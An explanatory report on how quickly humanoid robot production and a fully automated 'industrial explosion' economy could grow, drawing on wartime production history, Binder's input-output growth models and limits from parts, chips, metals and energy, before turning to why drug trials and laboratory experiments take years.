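The rubber programme had few plants to convert, but rubber and oil companies avoided a common delay by agreeing to share their patents and make one standard type of rubber, so each did not have to develop its own. Shell production in the present war has depended on ingredients as well as factories. The United States had stopped making the explosive TNT in 1986 and had to find it abroad.

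These cases suggest that factories can switch products quickly when the new product resembles the old one, its design is settled and the materials are available. Humanoid robots resemble cars in that both need motors, batteries, wiring and an assembly line. But the robots' design is still changing, and some of their parts come from small industries.

Governments at war can also order a company to stop making cars, which is unlikely to happen for robots. But Denain and Rivière point out that robots able to replace much of the world's manual labour could be worth far more than anything in the table. Manufacturers would then have stronger reasons to solve each problem quickly. It is unclear which difference matters more.

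### From past shocks to robots

Denain and Rivière apply the historical range by multiplying a robot's current annual growth by 1.4 and by 2.2. Quadruped production grows 2.3-fold a year, so a demand shock would raise this to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, doubling output every five to seven months. They give a rounded range of five to eight months.

For humanoids, they assume that growth slows before the shock to a doubling every nine months, and that production reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. The 2026 data make this look reasonable. Third-quarter shipments ran at an annual rate of 64,000, and doubling about every ten months would raise that to 200,000 by the end of 2027. Three years of growth at the faster, post-shock rates would then bring production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

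The upper end of that range is hard to defend. Going from 200,000 to 30 million in three years requires 5.3-fold growth each year, faster than the average for any case in the table, including rubber. A more cautious method uses the growth rates that factories reached after past shocks, without multiplying them by the robots' existing trend. If humanoid production grew as fast as Soviet tank production did, it would reach 1.4 million a year by the end of 2030. It would reach 4.4 million at the growth rate of American fighter production, and 18 million at that of American tank production.

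### Building or converting a robot factory

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière consider it one of the best comparisons for a humanoid robot factory, because assembling a car is mechanically similar to assembling a robot. They estimate that a new robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months with unlimited funding, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, but converting an existing car plant there can take only 6 to 10 months. Ford converted its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

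Tesla's conversion of its factory in Fremont, California, is now testing the estimate of 6 to 10 months. The last Model S and Model X cars left their production line in early May 2026, and Tesla cleared the old equipment in 46 days (IT之家, *特斯拉46天拆除Model S/X产线，为Optimus机器人量产铺路*, 2026). By 21 October, less than six months after the last car, the company had begun early production of its Optimus humanoid on the new line. The line can in principle make a million robots a year, but Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reported that Elon Musk expected it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. The whole conversion would then take at least 17 months, so the estimate better describes the time to the first robots.

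Most of the remaining delay comes from the robot itself. Tesla has not finished the hands, whose fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear, and its engineers worry that the custom gears may be unreliable. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk expects to solve these problems and deliver to outside customers around the end of 2027. Like Ford at Willow Run, Tesla has installed most of a large production line before settling the design.

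Tesla is also building a much larger Optimus factory in Texas, where it wants to eventually make 10 million robots a year. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that builders had only just cleared the site in March 2026 and had put up most of the main steel structure by September. That is quick for an American factory, but the slower work of installing and adjusting the machinery comes afterwards.

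Denain and Rivière estimate the factory space needed to make 10 million humanoid robots a year. They start from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility. It makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000. They assume it could realistically reach 6,000, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a typical car factory. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

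About 40,000 people could build these factories, and Denain and Rivière think 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The second estimate looks low, because RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, the new factories would need nearly 800,000. Larger plants should need fewer workers per robot, but perhaps not as few as the estimate implies. Even so, 800,000 is less than 1% of China's manufacturing workforce, so staffing is unlikely to be the main limit.

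### The parts that would run out first

Most of a humanoid robot's parts are plentiful, including cameras, batteries, bearings, wiring and simple motion sensors. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear units between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, but a robot's knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy leg. A 100-to-1 reducer converts a motor's 3,000 turns a minute into 30 at the joint, with nearly 100 times the turning force. A humanoid robot typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

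Denain and Rivière count three main types of reducer. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in places such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and compact strain wave gears fit into wrists and fingers. Factories make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. The low-to-medium-end robot in the study needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so current production of each type is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year.

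The table shows their limits for the scarcest parts, assuming that humanoids get the entire world supply. The last column gives how much production would have to grow to supply 5 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year from current supply | Growth needed for 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 10-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 10-fold |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 5-fold |
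| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 4-fold |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million | 4-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 3.3-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 1.3-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 1.1-fold |

Making a million robots a year with the same parts as the robot in the study would take 6 million planetary reducers, twice what the world makes. Doubling the supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers would only raise the limit to a million robots, at which point strain wave gears would also run short. Tesla's Fremont line alone would exceed the present limit. Musk has told investors that Optimus has no existing supply chain, so Tesla has to create one or make the parts itself.

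Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators (motorised moving units) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such hands could triple or more than triple the number of reducers per robot. Their basic robot has 22 reducers. If tripling that number added 44 strain wave gears, current supply would be enough for only about 214,000 robots. But warehouse work and light manufacturing may not need such hands. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers by improving the software.

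Reducers should be much easier to mass-produce than computer chips, because they require tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are already expanding aggressively and accepting lower profits than their Japanese competitors. Denain and Rivière expect reducer production to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. After a shock, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year.

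### Estimates for a shock at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine the two methods for a shock at the end of 2027 and estimate yearly production rates three years later.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | Above 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

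The humanoid estimates are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the historical comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. Drone production could increase sooner, since makers can start in ordinary workshops and the scarcest part is probably the propeller, which is much easier to make than a reducer.

The figures are annual rates at the end of 2030, so 3 million a year means 250,000 robots that December. To reach that rate from 200,000 a year, production has to grow about 2.5-fold a year, the pace Denain and Rivière already assume just before the shock. Their "clearly achievable" range therefore requires no acceleration. The plausible range requires growth of 2.9- to 3.7-fold a year, between the records for American fighters and American tanks.

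Forecasts that do not assume a leap in robots' ability are much lower. IDC (2026), another market research firm, expects humanoid shipments to pass 510,000 a year by 2030. Even at 10 million a year, it would take a century to make a billion robots, and billions of people do physical work.

Falling prices could help keep demand high. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that a humanoid costs about $100,000 and assumes that each doubling of production lowers the cost by 20%, as happened with solar power. After ten doublings, which would take production from 10,000 a year to about 10 million, a robot would cost around $11,000. The 20% is a middle value from other industries, where estimates range from 5% to 40%, so the final cost could be from about $600 to $60,000.

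### What could make growth faster or slower

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Superhuman AI could probably speed it up by finding faults on production lines, coordinating suppliers and redesigning robots to use fewer scarce parts. Better management would have helped Ford at Willow Run, where many of the delays came from design changes and staffing. If production grows 3.7-fold a year once the factories are open, opening them six months sooner nearly doubles the production rate at the end of 2030.

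The study also mostly sets aside robots that help build more robots. Including them would raise its estimates too, but probably not for the first year or two, when there would be few capable robots to do the work. Figure, an American company, plans to use its humanoids on its own production lines, according to The Robot Report.

Other assumptions make the estimates too high. The limits for parts assume that humanoid robots get the entire world supply, but other industries would still need some of it. An ordinary six-joint industrial arm uses about six reducers, so 570,000 arms a year could use more than 3 million. Many of those arms work in the car and electronics factories that humanoid makers would rely on. Reducer makers would also have to wait for additional precision machine tools.

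Reducer makers may also invest less freely than the study assumes. Like turbine makers, they have reason to fear overbuilding, since useful robots could arrive years late. Large advance orders would ease that fear. Toyota plans to put 400,000 robots into its own and its suppliers' factories from 2028, according to The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026). That total includes other kinds of robot and replacements for existing equipment, so it guarantees reducer makers much less new business than 400,000 additional robots would.

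Trade restrictions could slow growth further, because Chinese companies make nearly all of today's humanoids and are leading the expansion of reducer production. If China limited exports of these parts, or the United States refused to buy them, American factories would have to wait for new suppliers even if the world made enough of them.

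## How fast an economy of robots could expand itself

Denain and Rivière mostly left out robots that build more robots. But robots able to do all the work could build the mines, power stations and factories that the next robots need, so the number of human workers would no longer limit production. Several researchers have concluded that such an economy could double about once a year with today's machinery. If they are right, physical limits would delay rapid change by years rather than generations.

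In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, described how this "industrial explosion" might unfold in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and their factories together make a copy of themselves about once a year. The third stage is atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines assemble products atom by atom and might double in number within days or weeks. Davidson also discusses the industrial explosion in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* with the philosopher William MacAskill.

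The tenfold rise looks optimistic because, although good instructions can increase a factory's output, so large a rise would also require more factories. Atomically precise manufacturing doesn't exist yet. The robot stage is easier to estimate because, apart from the robots, it needs only industries that already operate. The most detailed study of it is the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* by Damon Binder, whose solar power design Denain and Ho cited.

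### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

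A made-up economy with two industries shows how to get a growth rate from such tables. In it, robots do all the work without pay, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. Each machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a machine shop makes two new machines a year, using 10 tonnes of steel for each.

| Needed to produce | Steel used up | Machines at work |
|---|---|---|
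| 1 tonne of steel a year | None | 0.1 |
| 1 machine a year | 10 tonnes | 0.5 |

Making one machine a year takes half a machine in the shop, plus one in the mill to supply the steel. Every 1.5 machines produce one new machine a year, or 0.67 per machine. Wear removes 0.1 per machine each year, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.57 a year. New machines immediately help build more, so the stock doubles in about 15 months.

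This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it produces. Reaching it requires the right mix of industries, which here is one machine in the shops for every two in the mills. If an economy with 30 machines kept 25 in the mills and 5 in the shops, it would make only 10 new machines a year and lose 3 to wear, so its growth rate would be 0.23. It would also leave 150 tonnes of steel unused each year.

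With hundreds of industries, the same calculation becomes x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x is the list of every industry's output. For each unit of yearly output, A gives the materials each industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and B the equipment and buildings it needs. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which some mix of industries satisfies the equation, with nothing left over for people to consume.

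### What the American data give

Binder used the American tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which cover about 400 industries. He added two industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres, so that every industry pays for the machines that replace its workers. The result depends mainly on how many hours a week the equipment runs.

| Use of equipment | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth rate if robots and computing cost 10 times as much |
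|---|---|---|---|
| As in today's factories | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.33 |
| Full capacity during existing shifts | 0.72 | 12 months | 0.42 |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.26 | 7 months | 0.69 |

These are continuously compounded rates, so an economy growing at 0.56 is 75% larger after a year. Binder expects a robot economy's growth rate to fall between those in the last two rows. Machines that run day and night may wear out faster, but he calculates that this would lower the round-the-clock rate by only about 0.025.

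The cost of robots has little effect on the result because they would pay for themselves quickly. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, earns back its price in about six weeks. Today's humanoids cost several times as much, which the last column of the table takes into account.

Binder repeated the calculation for other rich countries, using coarser data, and got similar rates, so the results do not seem to be peculiar to the United States. He excluded Ireland and Britain as outliers. Multinational companies' accounting inflates Ireland's output, and Britain's figures for capital looked unreliable.

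An economy growing this fast would devote much more of its output to heavy industry than today's does. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would take only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Binder warns against taking these shares literally, because prices would change too.

### How construction lags slow growth

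A half-built factory uses up steel and concrete but produces nothing. This matters little when an economy grows slowly, but in one that doubles every 10.5 months, materials that sit in an unfinished building for a year could otherwise have helped to more than double output.

A simplified version with a single industry shows the effect:

g = g0·exp(−(g − r)L)

Here g0 is the growth rate without delays, L is the average time in years between using materials and getting something useful from them, and r is the interest rate, which measured costs already include. With g0 = 0.79, r = 0.05 and L = half a year, g is about 0.60. Binder's full model gives 0.58 when every building and machine takes that long, which means the economy doubles in just over 14 months.

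Faster machinery raises growth less when lags are long. If L is two years, the simplified formula gives a growth rate of 0.40. Doubling g0 to 1.58 raises that rate only to 0.56, because most of the capital is not yet productive.

L is about half the building time, since builders use materials gradually and install the last of them just before opening. Binder thinks robot crews could build a factory in three to six months, which would make L two to three months. His evidence is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took 168 days to build. Chip plants usually take several times as long, but his model gives rapid growth even with slower construction.

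| Average lag for buildings | Growth rate with a 5-week lag for equipment | Growth rate with a 6-month lag for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The slowest combination still doubles output every 18 months. The equipment lag is the weaker part of the argument. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives each industry its own lag but counts only the time needed to make a product, not the wait for a production slot. A power transformer therefore takes three months in his model, although buyers typically wait more than two years.

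Leaving out the queue makes sense for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, because its transformer factories would grow as fast as their customers. But today's economy would start with queues, so leaving them out is less reasonable for the first few years.

### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

Like the imaginary economy with too many steel mills, the real one has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth, so Binder also modelled the transition, using a coarser table of 71 industries. In this model, a planner decides how much each industry produces and which industries get new capacity, while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

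| Output of electricity and other utilities | Equipment used as now | Equipment used round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times exclude construction lags. With lags he considers realistic, averaging four to six months, the first doubling takes about four years even with round-the-clock use. The second takes about two more years, because by then the economy has most of the machine builders and metalworks it needs.

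Binder uses electricity to measure progress because every industry needs it and it is among the slowest to grow. Machinery and metals double within months because they are such small industries that a modest share of the country's investment is enough to double them. Power takes longer because it is already a large industry and needs about $7.60 of plant for each dollar of yearly output. For example, if machinery makes up 1% of the economy's output and needs $1 of plant for each dollar of yearly output, doubling it would take investment equal to 1% of a year's output. If power makes up 2%, doubling it would take about 15%.

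Taking over existing buildings hardly speeds up expansion. Binder let his planner dismantle houses, shops and offices for their parts, and found that this saved a few months at most. Most of these buildings are already in use, and houses are poorly suited to use as factories.

The speed of the transition also depends only weakly on how much investors spend at the start. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a fully automated sector that reinvests all its output. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13%, about what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. Exponential growth makes up for most of the difference in initial investment, provided the new sector can make or buy everything it needs.

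Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, within the 10 to 20% that Amodei considered possible. The two forecasts differ after that, since doubling in two years means growth of 41% a year, which is above that range.

American power stations produce about 500 gigawatts on average, so even the first doubling would require another 500. GE Vernova hopes to make 30 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2030. At that rate, it would need almost 17 years to supply the extra power, even if every turbine ran without a break and went to the United States. Binder answers that machinery output grows first, and turbine factories grow with it. But makers of grid equipment also wait years for their own machines, and a delay like that at the start would push back everything that follows.

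### What the transition model takes for granted

Binder's model starts when AI and robots can already do every job in industry. Reaching that point requires more research, and Tesla's unfinished robot hands suggest that this could take a while. Businesses would also have to adopt the robots. Binder calls a few years of adoption "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty over whether sufficiently capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when predicting a date, but a few extra years could double the time between the AI's arrival and the changes that follow.

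Some delays would be shorter than in the model. Companies are already building robot factories and data centres, so part of the transition may be over before full automation begins.

Trade is a bigger problem. Binder holds it at today's level and has the United States make everything else, using the equipment its industries use now. That equipment includes machines that no American company makes, such as ASML's EUV printing machines. A dollar of imported machinery looks much like a dollar of domestic machinery in the tables, so the model can expand American output of both from the first day. In reality, the United States would have to import more or spend years learning to make the machines it now imports. A model of the whole world would avoid this error, but it would have to assume that countries keep trading freely.

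The perfect planner is another generous assumption. A reader commenting on Forethought's podcast pointed out that prices help an economy to calculate, which an advanced AI could do for itself, but also reveal what people want and what they would accept for their work. An AI could probably find out how much wood and time a table takes, but it would have more trouble finding out what the table is worth to each person.

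This matters less when factories are mostly making equipment for other factories. But even then, the planner would need to know what each plant can produce, and rival companies have good reasons to hide it. Competing owners might also all build the same kind of factory, or none of them might build one that everyone needs but that is unprofitable.

### Whether chips would set the limit

Averages may also hide a shortage of one component. If that component is too small to have its own row in the table, an industry can appear able to expand even though the shortage would delay everything that uses it. Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate.

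One reader commented on the series that doubling cutting-edge chip production every year could be the hardest part of doubling physical capital. Binder (posting as djbinder) replied that chips make up too small a share of the capital to be the limit, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for longer lead times. He was describing an economy that already has the right mix of industries.

The reader was not persuaded, and thought that enormously expanding such a complex industry might take a long time however much anyone spent, and that chips were likely to be a serious constraint on AI in the near future anyway. But the reader thought this was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. Another commenter suggested that older kinds of chip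 would be much easier to make in quantity.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States, is much more pessimistic. It estimates that an AI doing all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chipmaking capacity from 14% a year to 17–18% over the next two or three years. Capable humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in these factories except maintenance and repair.

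Chip production is slow to expand mainly because ASML can make only a limited number of lithography machines and because chipmakers must refine their processes by trial and error with real wafers. Defects can come from a combination of steps, so a change at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350. Simulations don't capture these effects, and some faults appear only when a factory runs a thousand wafers a day. Finding and fixing these faults has historically taken one to two years for the most advanced processes.

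The description of the factory is convincing, but the engineer calls the growth estimate "ultimately a guess". The estimate also covers only the first few years and counts wafers, not computing power, which has grown much faster because of better designs. The engineer says the estimate would change if AI helped ASML go from making about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's current plans could take it to about 110 in 2028 without that help.

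How much chips matter depends heavily on how much computing a robot worker needs. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that about 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. By that estimate, one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can replace about 130 workers. Replacing all of the roughly 160 million American workers would then take about 10 million H100s, and Nvidia alone will make the equivalent of 23 million in 2026. At that rate, making enough chips would take more than four years if each robot worker needed ten times as much computing, and 43 years if each needed a hundred times as much.

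Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so a hundred times the central figure is possible. Binder tested costs only up to ten times higher. He accepted in the comments that computing a thousand times more expensive could seriously slow growth, but he expected costs to fall quickly. Chips therefore seem unlikely to stop an industrial explosion if AI becomes efficient first, but quite likely to delay it if the first AIs that can replace workers need as much computing as the largest models.

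### Metals, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would use up the best mines and oil fields first. As ore gets poorer, miners have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal, which takes more equipment. Binder tested this by raising the capital that extraction needs, starting from the round-the-clock growth rate of 0.79.

| Capital needed for extraction | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only | Oil and gas only | All mining and drilling |
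|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 times | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

Metals barely affect the result. Copper is the most worrying common metal, because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would mean mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. Miners now work ore that is about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. Binder estimates that the ore grade would fall to 0.37% in an economy twice today's size, multiplying the capital needed per tonne by 1.4, and to about 0.15% in an economy ten times today's size, multiplying it by 3.3.

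At concentrations below about 0.1%, most copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch many wires and motors to aluminium, which is far more plentiful. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one but weighs half as much. Businesses have been slow to switch even when copper prices were high, although a real shortage would presumably push them harder.

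The supply of oil limits this expansion. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover roughly another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that building a second copy of today's economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Building an economy five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than the world can recover. Natural gas would last longer, and coal much longer, but burning that much of either would severely damage the climate.

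A growing economy would therefore have to replace oil after one or two doublings, and would be wise to replace coal and gas too. With the technology Binder expects for 2030, an economy running entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year, doubling every 18 months. One running on nuclear power would grow at 0.50 a year, doubling every 17 months. A commenter objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable solar supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar growth rate is too high.

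Each of these delays is modest, but they add up. Assuming round-the-clock use, Binder combines costlier energy and mining with lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and gets a growth rate of 0.59 per year, or a doubling time of 14 months.

### Consumption and who would buy the output

All these rates apply only if people consume none of the extra output. If they consume about as much of it as standard economic models of saving suggest, the combined rate falls from 0.59 to 0.32, and the economy doubles every 26 months.

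In the transition model, the first doubling of electricity takes 4.3 years if the economy reinvests half its output and lags average six months. It takes 5.3 years if the economy reinvests 30%, and 6.7 years if lags also average a year. Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't help, because the machine builders can't expand any faster.

Another reader of the series asked why limits on consumption don't rule out such growth, since people can only use so many cars. One answer is that factories would buy most of the output, as they do in Binder's model. But investors build factories because they expect someone to want the products eventually.

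Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double at least three times before the world ran out of obvious uses for it. Governments might also want more weapons, and an arms race has no natural limit. But poorer buyers might not be able to pay, since many of them would have lost their jobs to robots.

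### Whether governments could stop it

Binder expects regulation to slow the robots but not stop them. If one American state banned them, the factories would move to another, and a national ban would leave the United States behind China if China allowed them. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he argues that competition makes such restraint unstable and that output could double about once a year even under heavy regulation. In his example, two competing countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first has about twice the other's productive capacity.

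Binder underrates chokepoints in saying that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. An ordinary country could not equip a modern chip factory without machines from the Netherlands, and American export controls have already kept Huawei far behind Nvidia. A few governments acting together could slow everyone else for years, although they would have to resist the temptation to build such an economy themselves.

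A person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum argued more broadly that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This seems right. Input-output tables can show that a robot economy would have enough steel, but not whether voters would accept a smelter nearby.

### The last few tasks

Binder also considers what happens if robots can't do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that task. With 20 times as many people doing it, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years.

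This calculation holds only if the leftover task takes 5% of working hours and almost anyone can learn it. If the task were repairing chipmaking equipment and only a quarter of the workforce could learn it, the economy could grow only fivefold, and it would reach that limit in a little over two years. Training the workers could take about as long. But only about one in seven American workers is in manufacturing, construction or mining, so if the task took 5% of the hours in those industries alone, far more people would be available to take it up.

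The weak-links formula of Jones and Tonetti gives only a 3.6-fold rise in the same case, mainly because it leaves the replaced workers idle. Binder's claim is more realistic about where those workers would go, but less realistic about how quickly they would move. He also expects AI to master the remaining tasks before the limit matters. That may well happen, but it is a guess about technology, and economic tables can't support it.

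### Growth with better methods

So far Binder has assumed the production methods of 2017, when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. If robots made labour cheap, other methods would make more sense. In Part 3, he estimates that switching to them could raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

Some savings are easy to believe, since an automated mining company needs no office buildings, payroll department or drivers' cabs. Removing everything that exists only for human workers raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, even after allowing for construction lags.

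Binder also suggests making cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine built to run for 30 years is a poor investment when the economy could grow a billionfold in that time. The possible savings are less certain, because the AI model Claude estimated how far each type of equipment could be simplified, and no measurements support its estimates.

Older production methods could also speed up growth. An American steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which became a disadvantage as wages rose but would be an advantage if robots were cheap. Binder calculated growth rates from historical tables and found that the rate without labour costs has more than halved over seven decades. He then used his model to select the best method for each of 97 products from those used in five different years. When he added his other improvements, leaving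 out the shift to more labour because the older methods already include it, the rate reached 1.7 to 1.8.

This is clever but hard to test, because only some of the 97 products, such as electricity, are similar enough across the decades to compare in physical units. Counting only the most comparable products, and leaving out the human offices and cabs, gives a growth rate of 1.12, a doubling time of about seven months. That figure is more believable for an economy using known methods.

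One engineer commented that an economy of smaller machines could grow even faster, since many industrial processes speed up as machines shrink. The engineer estimated that a set of machines a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. But ovens and electric motors don't scale in the same way, and small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones.

### Power systems that double in weeks

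In a study of energy, Binder sets aside existing equipment and considers what physics allows. The central measure is the energy payback time, or how long a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than the panels can supply the energy to build more of them.

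An economy powered by today's solar panels would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting the whole supply chain, which is longer than for any other industry Binder examined. He therefore designed a panel that uses as little material as possible. It is a thin plastic film with a light-absorbing layer, stapled to the ground and made to last one year. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel.

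With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, this system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. The doubling time is at least 16 days after including construction lags and the energy used to build the panel factories. Slow transport between factories could lengthen this to about a month.

Nobody has built such a system. The light-absorbing layers are not yet in large-scale use, and researchers have tested an important catalyst in the batteries for only hundreds of hours. Caesium and iodine reserves would run short at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above today's world energy use. Seawater could supply iodine, though, and other designs might avoid caesium.

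Other industries would limit growth even if power could expand faster. In Binder's model of existing industry, which leaves out construction lags and human offices, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because steel and machine tools would then be the limit. He thinks mining and smelting could also speed up a lot. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and he finds it plausible that they would be harder to speed up than power.

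## Why laboratory experiments and clinical trials take the time they do

Cells divide at their own pace, and patients take months or years to get better or worse. Building laboratories and hospitals quickly with robots would not change this. Turning an idea into an approved medicine usually takes 12 to 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). Researchers spend part of that time thinking, which AI can already speed up, and the rest waiting for living things to respond or for materials, clinics and volunteers to become available.

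### From an idea to an approved drug

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein that they think contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it and test it in cells and animals. The drug then goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I tests its safety and dose, Phase II tests for signs that it works, and Phase III compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo (a dummy treatment) in a larger group. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results.

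In the table, the discovery time comes from *AI in Drug Discovery*, the FDA's typical figures for each phase come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), and the review time comes from OpenAI.

| Stage | Usual time | Thinking | Waiting on living things | Queueing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 3 to 6 years | Choosing a target, designing molecules | Growing cells, observing animals | DNA, animals, laboratory time |
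| Phase I, 20 to 100 people | Several months | Choosing doses | Watching for side effects before raising the dose | Permission to start, volunteers |
| Phase II, up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Designing the trial, analysing results | Seeing whether patients improve | Clinics, suitable patients |
| Phase III, 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Designing the trial, analysing results | Following patients for months or years | Many clinics, suitable patients |
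| FDA review | About 10 months | Reading and checking | None | Reviewers and inspectors |

The clinical period takes a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. The stages themselves seem to take less time. Six months for Phase I plus the longest times in the table for everything after it, including the review, add up to about 7.3 years. So in a typical programme, at least a year and probably much more passes between trials while the company analyses one, raises money for the next and waits for permission to start it.

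Trials have also slowed, from an average of 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018. The FDA's review, by contrast, shortened from 26.6 months in 1992 to 9.9 months, so abolishing it would now save less than a year. Regulators affect the timetable much more when they decide what a trial must prove. Only 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I win approval.

AI is already speeding up the paperwork. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* collects companies' own claims, including that Merck cut the time needed for the first draft of a report from 180 hours to 80, and that Novo Nordisk cut it from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Nobody has independently replicated these results. The time saved would also be small compared with the whole clinical period. Certara, which sells software for this work, says that a finished report usually takes 83 days from the moment a trial closes its database. At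 that rate, three trials in a row would require about eight months of report writing, or 8% of the clinical period.

### How long an experiment takes

In *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), the biologist and editor Niko McCarty explains that most experiments in molecular biology begin with cloning, which means copying a piece of DNA, pasting it into a loop and inserting the loop into living cells. Each step takes several hours to a day, and the whole process takes up to a week.

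Much of the time is spent waiting for cells to multiply. A researcher who has altered one cell and needs a million copies has to wait for 20 doublings. The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, so this takes just under seven hours. Human cells divide about once a day, so the same 20 doublings take 20 days. A cleverer researcher might need fewer attempts, but each attempt with human cells would still take 20 days.

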